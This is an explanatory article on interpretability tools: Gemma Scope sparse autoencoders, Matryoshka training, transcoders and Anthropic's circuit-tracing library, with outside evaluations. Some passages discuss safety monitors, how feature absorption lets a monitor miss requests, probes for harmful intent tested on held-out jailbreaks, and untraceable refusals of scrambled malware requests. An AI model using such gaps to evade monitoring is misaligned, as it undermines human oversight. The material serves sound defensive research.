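A second change dealt with features that are active almost everywhere. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, explained why the original penalty permits them. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features and ten are active on an average token. Each feature might be active on 1 percent of tokens, or ten might be active on half of all tokens and the other 990 on about half a percent. L0 is the same in both cases, so the original penalty is too. But a feature that is active on half of all tokens is usually hard to interpret.

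Smith and colleagues tested a remedy that adds a penalty term based on the square of each feature's frequency. In this example, the squared frequencies add up to 0.1 in the even case and about 2.5 in the uneven one, so frequent features are penalized heavily. Gemma Scope 2 uses a related penalty. McDougall and colleagues used an aggressive version of it to eliminate every feature that was active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

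Smith and colleagues were not sure that this was an improvement. Some frequent features may represent something real that nobody has yet interpreted. Training might also split one obscure feature into several rarer, equally obscure ones, which would improve the statistics without helping anyone understand the model.

Matryoshka training, named after the nested Russian dolls, addresses a more troublesome fault called feature absorption. *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a feature that is active on every word starting with E except "elephant". This happens because training adds a penalty of λ for each active feature. Describing "elephant" with one feature for the initial letter and another for the animal incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the animal feature's direction already includes the letter's, the letter feature can stay off, which reduces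 the penalty to λ with no loss of accuracy.

Absorption is a problem for safety because the gaps it leaves in a feature are hard to notice. A feature might seem to represent requests for dangerous chemicals, even after people have checked it on hundreds of examples. If a more specific feature has absorbed requests about pesticides, a monitor that relies on the general feature will miss them.

A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation several times, using progressively larger parts of the same dictionary. In the MATS participants' version, the first 128 features have to do the job alone, then the first 512, then 2,048, 8,192 and finally all 32,768. Training adds up the errors:

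error = ‖x − x′₁₂₈‖² + ‖x − x′₅₁₂‖² + … + ‖x − x′₃₂₇₆₈‖²

Suppose the letter feature is among the first 128 and the elephant feature is not. If the letter feature doesn't activate on "elephant", the smallest dictionary has no feature to replace it and its error rises. Training therefore pushes general features to stay general, while the larger dictionaries add detail.

In its announcement, Google DeepMind credits the Matryoshka technique with resolving "certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope", though "reducing" would have been a safer word. Smith and colleagues credited Matryoshka SAEs with substantial progress on absorption, but the MATS participants point to an opposite problem, feature hedging, in which a dictionary that is too small blends related concepts into one feature. The innermost part of a Matryoshka SAE is a very small dictionary, so reducing absorption can make hedging worse.

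In 2024 the team trained its SAEs for chat models on ordinary documents formatted to look like conversations. For Gemma Scope 2, it instead took real user prompts from two public datasets, had the Gemma models answer them, and continued training the base SAEs on the resulting conversations. This should help the SAEs capture features that matter mainly in conversation, such as those involved in refusing a request.

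### Releasing a tool after moving on from it

In a March 2025 post, Smith and colleagues announced that their team was giving lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs for the moment. SAEs had done worse than a much simpler method on a practical safety task, and other groups had reported similarly disappointing results. The team suspected that the field had put too much effort into SAEs, though it did not consider them useless.

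*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published weeks before Gemma Scope 2, discusses the team's earlier mistakes more openly. During 2024 the team had judged SAEs largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. It could improve that score but did not know how much a slightly smaller error would help anyone trying to make a model safe. It now thinks it would have learned more, and sooner, by testing SAEs on practical tasks from the beginning.

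The same team that thought the field was overinvested in SAEs released the largest collection of them so far. In doing so, it repeated that it had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools and hoped that others would still find them useful. The case against developing SAEs is stronger than the case against using them, because much of the objection is that they cost a lot to train and often do no better than cheaper methods. Once Google has paid for the training, a researcher can try one with a few lines of code, and even a modest chance of learning something may justify an afternoon's work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* applies similar reasoning to a type of transcoder, which it recommends as a standard tool for anyone who already has a trained one.

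The team also still valued SAEs for discovery. To train a simple detector for deception, researchers must first suspect deception and collect examples of it. An SAE can reveal something nobody thought to look for, so it suits open-ended work better than tasks with a known target.

The team said it went ahead with the release because more and more people were using SAEs and the first release had led to good research. It may also have had less generous motives. McDougall and colleagues dated their paper 16 September 2025, so most of the work was probably done by the time the team published its new strategy, and abandoning it would have wasted a lot of computing. The release also attracts researchers to Gemma rather than a competitor's open model. Outside demand seems to have kept the project going after the team's own enthusiasm had faded.

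The release could still steer outsiders towards a method that its makers doubt. A doctoral student looking for a project will find trained SAEs for every layer of five models, with tutorials, and may choose them for that reason. This worries me less because the simplest alternative, a linear probe (a small classifier trained on activations), needs no such release. It takes so little compute that the student can train one the same day. Methods that are both expensive and unproven lose out, because nobody has paid for a comparable set.

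A lab also influences outside work through the questions it suggests. The 2024 paper listed problems for others to tackle, including a group on improving SAEs and the question of whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts. Both are missing from the 2025 list. McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited about new SAE designs and more interested in large-scale analysis of how features interact and in practical tasks such as debugging strange behaviour. They also ask others to find tasks on which SAEs can compete with simple methods, having looked for such tasks themselves with little success.

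The team's new working habits make outside research more important. It now aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and recommends that exploratory projects end with a test on an objective task. It accepts that part of the field should do slower, curiosity-driven science, although its members disagree about how much. A reader commenting on the post objected that such reasoning steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Both positions are reasonable, and a public release lets researchers act on either. People outside Google can spend years on questions about Gemma's features that the team would have dropped after two weeks.

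### What the release preserves

Google DeepMind published both collections under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that allows anyone to copy, change and redistribute the SAEs, even commercially, if they give credit. Google cannot revoke the licence for people who follow its terms, so if the company deleted the files, anyone with a copy could legally put them back online. Google released the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models under its own, more restrictive terms. It adopted a standard open-source licence only with Gemma 4, as Raschka notes in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*.

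Researchers were still using the 2024 SAEs more than two years after their release. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* includes them as a comparison in its experiments on Gemma 2 2B. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers continued training 16,000-feature Gemma Scope SAEs from four layers on text for detecting AI writing. They did not need permission or a new compute grant from Google, and they could start from dictionaries already trained on billions of tokens.

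A shared set of SAEs also makes results easier to check. If one group reports that a feature represents flattery, another can load the same SAE and test that feature. If each group had trained its own SAE, a disagreement might just reflect differences between the SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 includes some SAEs that differ only in the random numbers used to start training, so researchers can test how much a finding depends on chance.

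### What it leaves out

Google DeepMind trained the SAEs for the base models using text from the same distribution as Gemma's pretraining data. It has not released this data or the petabytes of stored activations. It does provide Mishax, an internal tool for accessing Gemma's activations, and a tutorial on training JumpReLU SAEs. With these, outsiders can learn the method and train SAEs on other text, but they cannot repeat the original training exactly.

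Researchers can improve a few SAEs by training them further, but correcting a fault like absorption throughout the suite means retraining all the SAEs from scratch. The move to Matryoshka training took 110 petabytes of storage and a lab willing to pay for it. If someone finds another fault in 2027, it will remain in most of the collection unless there is a third release.

Staff time is another limit. The 2024 paper has ten authors and the 2025 paper has six. Callum McDougall, one of the six, did most of the work on the project and is the only contact named in Google's guide. If he moved to other work, the files would remain, but users might have nobody to ask when an SAE behaves strangely.

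Neither release includes SAEs for Gemini, Google's closed model. Gemma's SAEs would not work on Gemini, because each SAE's dictionary consists of directions in one model's activations. SAEs trained for Gemini would not help outsiders much unless Google also let them read Gemini's activations. Only Google can check whether a method that works on Gemma also works on Gemini.

Even within the Gemma family, the tools soon lagged behind new models. Google released Gemma 4 in 2026 but had no SAE available for it that spring, so the *BioRefusalAudit* researchers trained their own. In July, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page still presented the Gemma 3 tools as the current version.

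Outsiders have begun to fill the gap. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* offers Matryoshka SAEs for base versions of the new models through Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. In *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, Andrew Tawfeek (atawfeek) then tried three from that collection on the chat version of a small Gemma 4 model. They failed badly. At the worst layer, their squared error was about a thousand times that of guessing the average activation every time. In 2024, by contrast, Lieberum and colleagues had found that SAEs for the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on its chat version. Researchers evidently cannot count on base SAEs working on chat models, which makes Google's separate chat SAEs for Gemma 3 more valuable than they might seem.

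To repair the SAEs, Tawfeek continued training each one on about 25 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what Google DeepMind used. Afterwards, the SAEs reproduced 81 to 87 percent of the variation in the activations. Broad coverage is harder to achieve this way. The most complete set for a Gemma 4 model may be in *gemma-loupe*, for which Viv Shaw (rhizomatous) trained SAEs on all 35 text layers of the small E2B model. The set covers one site per layer, at one width, and was trained only on English text. Its 35 SAEs have about 5.3 billion parameters in total, around half a percent of what Google DeepMind trained for Gemma 3.

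## Open circuit-tracing tools

A sparse autoencoder can show that a model represents Texas while it reads a question about Dallas, but not whether the Texas feature affected the answer. On 27 March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing such effects with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and by how much, when the model produced a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time. Two months later Anthropic released free software for drawing these graphs for open-weight models.

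### Transcoders

The MLP, the part of each layer that processes each word position separately, makes influence hard to trace because its inputs interact. Suppose one of its units stays at zero unless its inputs add up to more than 5, and "Dallas" and "state" each contribute 3. Neither word activates the unit alone, but together they do, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

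A transcoder gets around this by standing in for the MLP. It has the same parts as an SAE, but it learns to turn the MLP's input x into an approximation of the MLP's output y:

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

ŷ = W_dec a

The vector a lists how active each feature is. A transcoder is trained much like an SAE, but it learns to reproduce the MLP's output from x, while an SAE is trained to reproduce x itself. An SAE's features therefore describe what the model represents at that point but not what the MLP does with it. A transcoder feature still has a threshold, but its score before the threshold is a plain sum, so the score can be split into a contribution from each input.

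Before these two papers, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had used transcoders to trace circuits, the chains of features behind a particular behaviour, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Their algorithm extends the most important paths one step at a time, keeps the strongest few at each step and merges them into a graph. Ameisen and colleagues describe the core logic of their own graphs as essentially the same, but they added a new kind of transcoder, a way to account for errors, and more thorough pruning.

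### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the imitation of that layer's MLP and every later one. The approximation for the third layer therefore uses features from all three layers so far:

ŷ₃ = D₁→₃ a₁ + D₂→₃ a₂ + D₃→₃ a₃

Here a₁ holds the activations of the first layer's features, and D₁→₃ is the table of what those features write to the third layer.

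Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter graphs than per-layer ones, because models often carry a concept through many layers with little change. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph collapsed these into features in the first layer. In one comparison, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

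The shorter, cross-layer graph can also be less accurate. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other in later layers. The cross-layer graph omits this interaction, which may actually occur in the model.

Cross-layer transcoders are also very large. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, a feature in the first layer needs 26 sets of output weights, while one in the last layer needs one. The larger of the two open cross-layer transcoders for that model has 2.5 million features. If they are spread evenly over the layers, each needs an average of 13.5 sets, and the transcoder has about 84 billion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as the model itself.

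Many universities can still train one. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on a single H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or a little over a day on a machine with eight. Training 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 20 days on the eight-chip machine.

### Building a graph

Attention is the other place where inputs interact. The model calculates how much each word should draw on each earlier word, and this pattern depends on the activations. The scaling factors in the normalisation steps, which keep activations to a standard size, also depend on the activations. The method runs the model once on the prompt, records these patterns and factors, and holds them fixed, so that only multiplication and addition remain between one feature and the next.

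An edge in the graph is the activation of the source feature multiplied by its direct effect on the target:

edge from s to t = a_s × w_st

For per-layer transcoders, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) breaks the direct effect w_st into three parts: the direction the source feature writes, the direction the target feature reads, and the combined effect of all the fixed routes between them. For a cross-layer transcoder, the calculation sums the effects from every layer before the target that the source writes to. All the edges into a feature add up to its score before the threshold is applied.

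Transcoders copy MLPs imperfectly, and their errors build up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer research model with their best cross-layer transcoder, the altered model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. They therefore calculate what the transcoders miss on each prompt and add it back as error nodes, which makes the altered model's output exactly match the original's. But error nodes have no inputs and nobody can interpret them, so a path traced back to one stops there.

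Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the method ignores whether each edge is positive or negative and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of these direct shares, A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and the total influence is:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

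A researcher then has to label the remaining features and group those that play the same role into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the cases they needed.

### Dallas to Austin in invented numbers

Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph has three features: Texas, American football, and "say a capital", which makes the model more likely to name a capital city. The final node is the score the model uses to calculate the probability of "Austin".

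| Source | Target | Activation × direct effect | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "Dallas" | Texas | | 8.0 |
| The word "state" | Texas | | 1.0 |
| Error node | Texas | | 1.0 |
| The word "capital" | Say a capital | | 4.0 |
| The word "state" | Say a capital | | 1.0 |
| The word "Dallas" | American football | | 1.0 |
| Texas | Austin | 10 × 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Say a capital | Austin | 5 × 0.5 | 2.5 |
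| The word "Dallas" | Austin | | 1.5 |
| Error node | Austin | | 0.8 |
| American football | Austin | 1 × 0.2 | 0.2 |

The edges into the Texas feature add up to 10. If that is above the feature's threshold, its activation is also 10. Each unit of Texas activation adds 0.5 to Austin's score, so the edge from Texas to Austin is 10 × 0.5 = 5.0. Austin's total score is 10, so half of it comes through Texas. Another 15 percent comes directly from "Dallas", a shortcut the model could have learned from seeing the two cities mentioned together.

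The American football feature accounts for only 2 percent of the influence on Austin, so pruning removes it first. Error nodes account for 13 percent, 8 percent directly and 5 percent through Texas, which gets a tenth of its input from an error node. The other 87 percent, called the replacement score, can be traced back to words in the prompt. Removing American football lowers the score to 85 percent, because the method counts pruned features as errors. In one real comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the replacement score was 61 percent with cross-layer transcoders and 37 percent with per-layer ones.

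We can also use the graph to make a testable prediction. Suppose the runner-up, Albany, has a score of 6, none of it from Texas. A lead of d points makes a word e^d times as likely, so Austin's 4-point lead initially makes it about 55 times as likely as Albany. Setting the Texas feature to zero takes 5 points from Austin, which should make Albany about 2.7 times as likely as Austin. The "say a capital" feature receives nothing from Texas, so it should stay the same, and the model should still name a capital city.

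### Testing graphs on the original model

The test has to use the original model, because the graph describes a modified copy that may produce the same answer in a different way. Lindsey and colleagues ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model's output changed to other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland changed the output to "Sacramento". The researchers also found that the Dallas features contributed to the answer "Austin" directly, as well as through the Texas features.

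In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the swap on Gemma 2 2B. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original strength. Austin's probability fell from 44 to 9 percent, and Sacramento became the most likely answer at 30 percent. The result is good evidence that the Texas features can control the answer, but weaker evidence of how much they normally contribute, because these changes are much larger than removing a feature.

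Interventions don't always have the expected effect. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91.

Ameisen and colleagues systematically compared the influence between pairs of features in their graphs with what happened when they removed the first feature of each pair. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is fairly strong, but predictions were much worse for effects many layers later. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because the usual intervention holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so any direct effects before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

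### The library

On 29 May 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library for tracing circuits in open-weight models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits two participants in its fellows programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, with developing the library. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who led the work on the original method, mentored them. Decode Research integrated the library into its website, Neuronpedia.

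The first release worked with Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. For Gemma, it used transcoders that Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic, had already trained for Gemma Scope. This is partly why outsiders could use Anthropic's method immediately.

With a few lines of code, a researcher can load a model and its transcoders, draw a graph for a prompt, label and group the features in a browser, and change their activations to test an explanation. The library needs only one prompt, while some earlier tools needed a whole dataset. It can run Gemma 2 2B on the free chips in Google's Colab service. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that computing a graph took seconds for the smallest model it studied and a minute or two for one with 14 billion parameters.

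Neuronpedia's version requires no programming. Anyone can type a prompt, wait a few seconds and share the resulting graph as a link. Researchers can also upload graphs made with other software or for other models. Lin (2025) reports in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June, about two weeks after the release. Users probably made many of these out of curiosity, since typing a prompt is much easier than working out what the graph means.

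### What others added

The August 2025 update added support for cross-layer transcoders and included open transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Neuronpedia's users could now suppress or strengthen features in the browser, as Lin (2025) describes in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. In Lin's demonstration, suppressing the Texas features on the Dallas prompt produced "Albany". The site also began drawing graphs for Qwen3 4B, one of Alibaba's open models, but only for prompts of up to 64 tokens, or a few sentences.

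By November 2025 Hanna and colleagues had added their own transcoders to the library for Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They had also connected the library to NNsight, a tool that works with many more language models, but this option was slower and still experimental.

In April 2026 Hanna and Zheng Zhao added support for a different type of transcoder, so users could load a set that Zhao and others had trained at Meta. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced this and an extension that covers attention, from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in China.

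The page for version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer* lists cross-layer transcoders for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B and per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The tool can use the transcoders that McDougall and colleagues released in Gemma Scope 2. The installable package comes from a copy of the code under the account Caerii, although the page's requested citation is for Decode Research's repository. The difference may not matter, but researchers who want others to repeat their work should record exactly which copy they used.

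The library does not train transcoders, so tracing a model that lacks them requires another tool and funding for the chips. Two other projects provide training code, and neither needs Anthropic's help to continue. The open-source research group EleutherAI released code in August 2025 that needs relatively little hardware. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library, trains cross-layer transcoders and draws attribution graphs. Its funders include the German research ministry, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving.

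In late November 2026 Neuronpedia still offered the circuit tracer, but its menu listed the tool's last major update as April. The site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, had moved on to other methods, introducing Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text, in May and Anthropic's Jacobian lens in July. People can still use and extend the circuit tracer, but most of the new effort now seems to go elsewhere.

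### What Anthropic did not release

Anthropic published the method in detail and released code that applies it to other companies' models. It did not release Claude's weights or the transcoders it had trained on Claude, including the 30-million-feature transcoder used for the Haiku findings. It also did not release the 18-layer research model that many of the method's measurements come from.

Outsiders can examine the Haiku graphs that Anthropic chose to publish, which Neuronpedia also hosts. They can read the texts that activate a feature and judge whether a label such as "Texas" fits. But they can't change "Dallas" to "Houston" in a prompt and generate a new graph, or suppress the Texas features and see how Haiku's output changes, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the published findings on Haiku itself.

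Repeating an experiment on Gemma doesn't directly test Anthropic's claim about Haiku. The Dallas result on Gemma 2 2B is evidence that the method works on more than one model and that two models solve the problem in a similar way. But if Gemma had used only the shortcut, Anthropic's account of Haiku could still have been correct. This limitation matters more for behaviour that a small open model doesn't have at all.

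Like SAEs for Gemini, the Haiku transcoders would be of little use without access to the model's activations. Anthropic could instead draw graphs on its own servers for approved researchers, much like the arrangement Casper and colleagues describe for analysing a model without copying it. Each graph would reveal a little about how Claude works, but Anthropic has already accepted that disclosure for the graphs it published. Even a small number of new prompts would let outsiders check whether the published examples are typical.

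### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the published examples are not typical. They found that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples come from that quarter.

One common reason for failure is that the method takes the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because it drew on the part of the prompt containing option B. The graph did not show why the model attended to that option rather than 1776 or 1865, so it did not explain how the model chose the correct answer.

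Anthropic published a remedy four months later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that attention compares two positions, the word that is looking for information and a word that might supply it. Leaving out bias and error terms, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ Mᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of features at the first and second positions, and Mᵢⱼ is how much that pair raises or lowers the score. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, but a researcher can sort them by size and read the largest. In the multiple-choice example, "correct answer" features on option B drew the model's attention there. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated them on another option, the model's answer changed.

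Kamath and colleagues used SAEs instead of transcoders for these graphs, because too many different routes through attention can connect two distant transcoder features. The drawback is that, with SAEs, one feature's influence on another through an MLP is no longer linear, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve.

The OpenMOSS extension, built by a university team, replaces attention as well as the MLPs with parts made of sparse features. Neuronpedia has been able to draw these graphs for Qwen3 1.7B since April 2026, so outsiders can study attention in at least one small open model.

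Reconstruction error is harder to fix. Even the largest transcoder for Haiku had an average normalised error of about 22 percent, and the error can be much higher on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious weakness for safety research, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often use strange prompts. Larger transcoders with more varied training data should help, but nobody has solved the problem.

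The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. In Haiku, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know what switched the "can't answer" features off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works only if the researcher already suspects what is missing.

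Each graph covers only one prompt. In a joint review from August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out that a graph can show how a model calculates 57 + 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general. One possible solution is to study the fixed connections between features, which are the same for every prompt. But many of the strongest connections link features that are never active together, so they have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this problem by weighting each connection by how strongly its two features are active together. The weighting made more of the connections interpretable, but it handles suppression badly because a feature that reliably switches another off is never active at the same time as that feature.

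Long prompts also create a practical problem, because doubling the number of words roughly doubles the number of active features and quadruples the number of possible edges. The library limits how many features it traces (7,500 by default), which keeps the graph manageable but may leave out something important. An AI agent's record of a day's work, with hundreds of thousands of tokens, is far longer than the prompts in these examples.

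Researchers also have to read and group the features by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group them automatically into supernodes that Neuronpedia can display. Better automation would also help with the limit that each graph covers only one prompt, since a researcher could compare hundreds of graphs instead of spending hours on one.

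## What outside researchers have found with the released tools

Gemma Scope and the circuit-tracing library are free, so the number of people who try them is weak evidence of their value. That number is also hard to measure. Some papers cite Gemma Scope in passing without using its SAEs. One automated script can add hundreds of downloads to the count, while a university department that shares a single copy adds only one. Neither citations nor downloads would show that a student had worked with the SAEs for a month, found nothing and published nothing.

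Neuronpedia's count of attribution graphs has similar problems. Users made almost 5,000 graphs in the first two weeks. The total had passed 7,000 by early August 2025, according to a joint review of circuit research by Lindsey and colleagues. The rate had fallen from over 300 graphs a day to about 40, presumably because curious visitors had moved on. The count also leaves out everyone who runs the library on their own computer, who are more likely to be doing research.

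Papers that report using a tool are better evidence, because someone had to complete work with it. New ones were still appearing in October 2026, such as *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026), which uses an SAE from the 2024 release. But some papers use a method without using the released files. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies Anthropic's method, with newly trained transcoders, to a model that handles both images and text. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuit tracing as one step in checking whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal computation.

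### Known and unknown names

Language models often invent facts about unfamiliar people and things. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used Gemma Scope to test whether Gemma 2 represents the difference between familiar and unfamiliar names.

They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the 2B and 9B models for facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the names in between. Then they recorded which SAE features were active on the last token of each name and scored every feature in every layer:

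score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature on four types of name. If 90 percent of unknown players activate a feature and 10 percent of known ones do, its score for players is 0.8. If the same feature scores only 0.3 for songs, it probably represents something narrower than "I don't know this", so they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types. The top-ranked feature is active on altered names such as "Michael Joordan", the film title "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song title "Turquoise Submarine". A matching feature for known names is active on the real versions.

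The researchers tested whether the model uses these features by steering it, which means adding a feature's direction to its activations while it writes. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it normally declined to answer. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, it declined almost all of them. It also refused to answer a question about a well-known basketball player.

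The added direction was about twice as large as the activation, so this test shows that the feature can control refusals but not how much it normally contributes. In a second test, which is more informative about its normal contribution, the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the model could write in that direction, and refusals became much rarer. Steering had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

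Gemma Scope let Ferrando and Obeso search every layer of two models without training an SAE. They did the work in the MATS programme, with help from two co-authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who belonged to the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope. But they began with a question and a set of labelled names, so a much simpler classifier might have found a similar direction.

### Linear probes and AxBench

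The usual simple classifier is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds an offset:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A score above zero means yes. Suppose a probe for harmful requests has the weights 2 and −1 and an offset of −1. An activation of (1.5, 0.5) then scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe classifies the request as harmful. Training a probe for Gemma 2 9B means learning 3,585 numbers, compared with about 940 million for one of the larger SAEs. However, unlike an SAE, a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect.

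In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with probes and other methods at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, a choice that should have favoured the SAEs. They had a language model write texts with and without each concept.

Half of the benchmark measures how well a method detects a concept, using AUROC, the probability that the method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The other half measures steering. Another language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The answer's overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

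| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

"Difference in means" takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. This simple calculation beat the SAEs at both tasks. Even counting words detected concepts far better than an SAE feature chosen by its label. This also shows that the detection test was fairly easy, because the vocabulary of the generated texts revealed whether the concept was present.

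The last two rows suggest that many of the labels were wrong. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering did not improve, so better labels solved only part of the problem. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept is not always good for producing it.

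### A test on 113 datasets

An SAE might still be useful as one option among several. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding from Gemma 2 9B's activations whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they picked whichever of five ordinary kinds of classifier did best on a validation set and measured how well it did on new data. They repeated this with a classifier built on Gemma Scope features as an additional option.

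The second researcher chose the SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average. An extra option can lower the average because it sometimes scores best on the validation set by luck.

Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions in which they expected SAEs to help. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and deliberately mislabelled up to half of the examples. On average, the SAEs brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. They also often did worse than a linear probe when the test data differed from the training data, for instance in language.

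SAEs revealed faults in some datasets, because a person can see what an SAE's features respond to. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by reading the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

The March 2025 post in which Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority described a test of the same kind. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that the detector was not trained on. It expected SAEs to do well because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn spurious patterns in the training data.

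The training set combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and created harmless requests that looked harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous-sounding request contained. The team used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used jailbreaks held out of training.

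A linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B's chat version scored an AUROC of 1.0 in training and validation, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. No single SAE feature matched it, although the best one came close in some cases after the team trained the SAEs further on chat data. Detectors that combined five or more features were almost perfect on familiar requests but, contrary to the team's prediction, did worse on unfamiliar ones.

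Part of the explanation is that SAEs lose information. The team trained linear probes on the model's activations and on the SAE's reconstruction of them. Using the reconstruction lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar test requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Further training on chat data reduced the second drop to 0.039. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had missed the concept of harmful intent or the model had no single concept of that kind.

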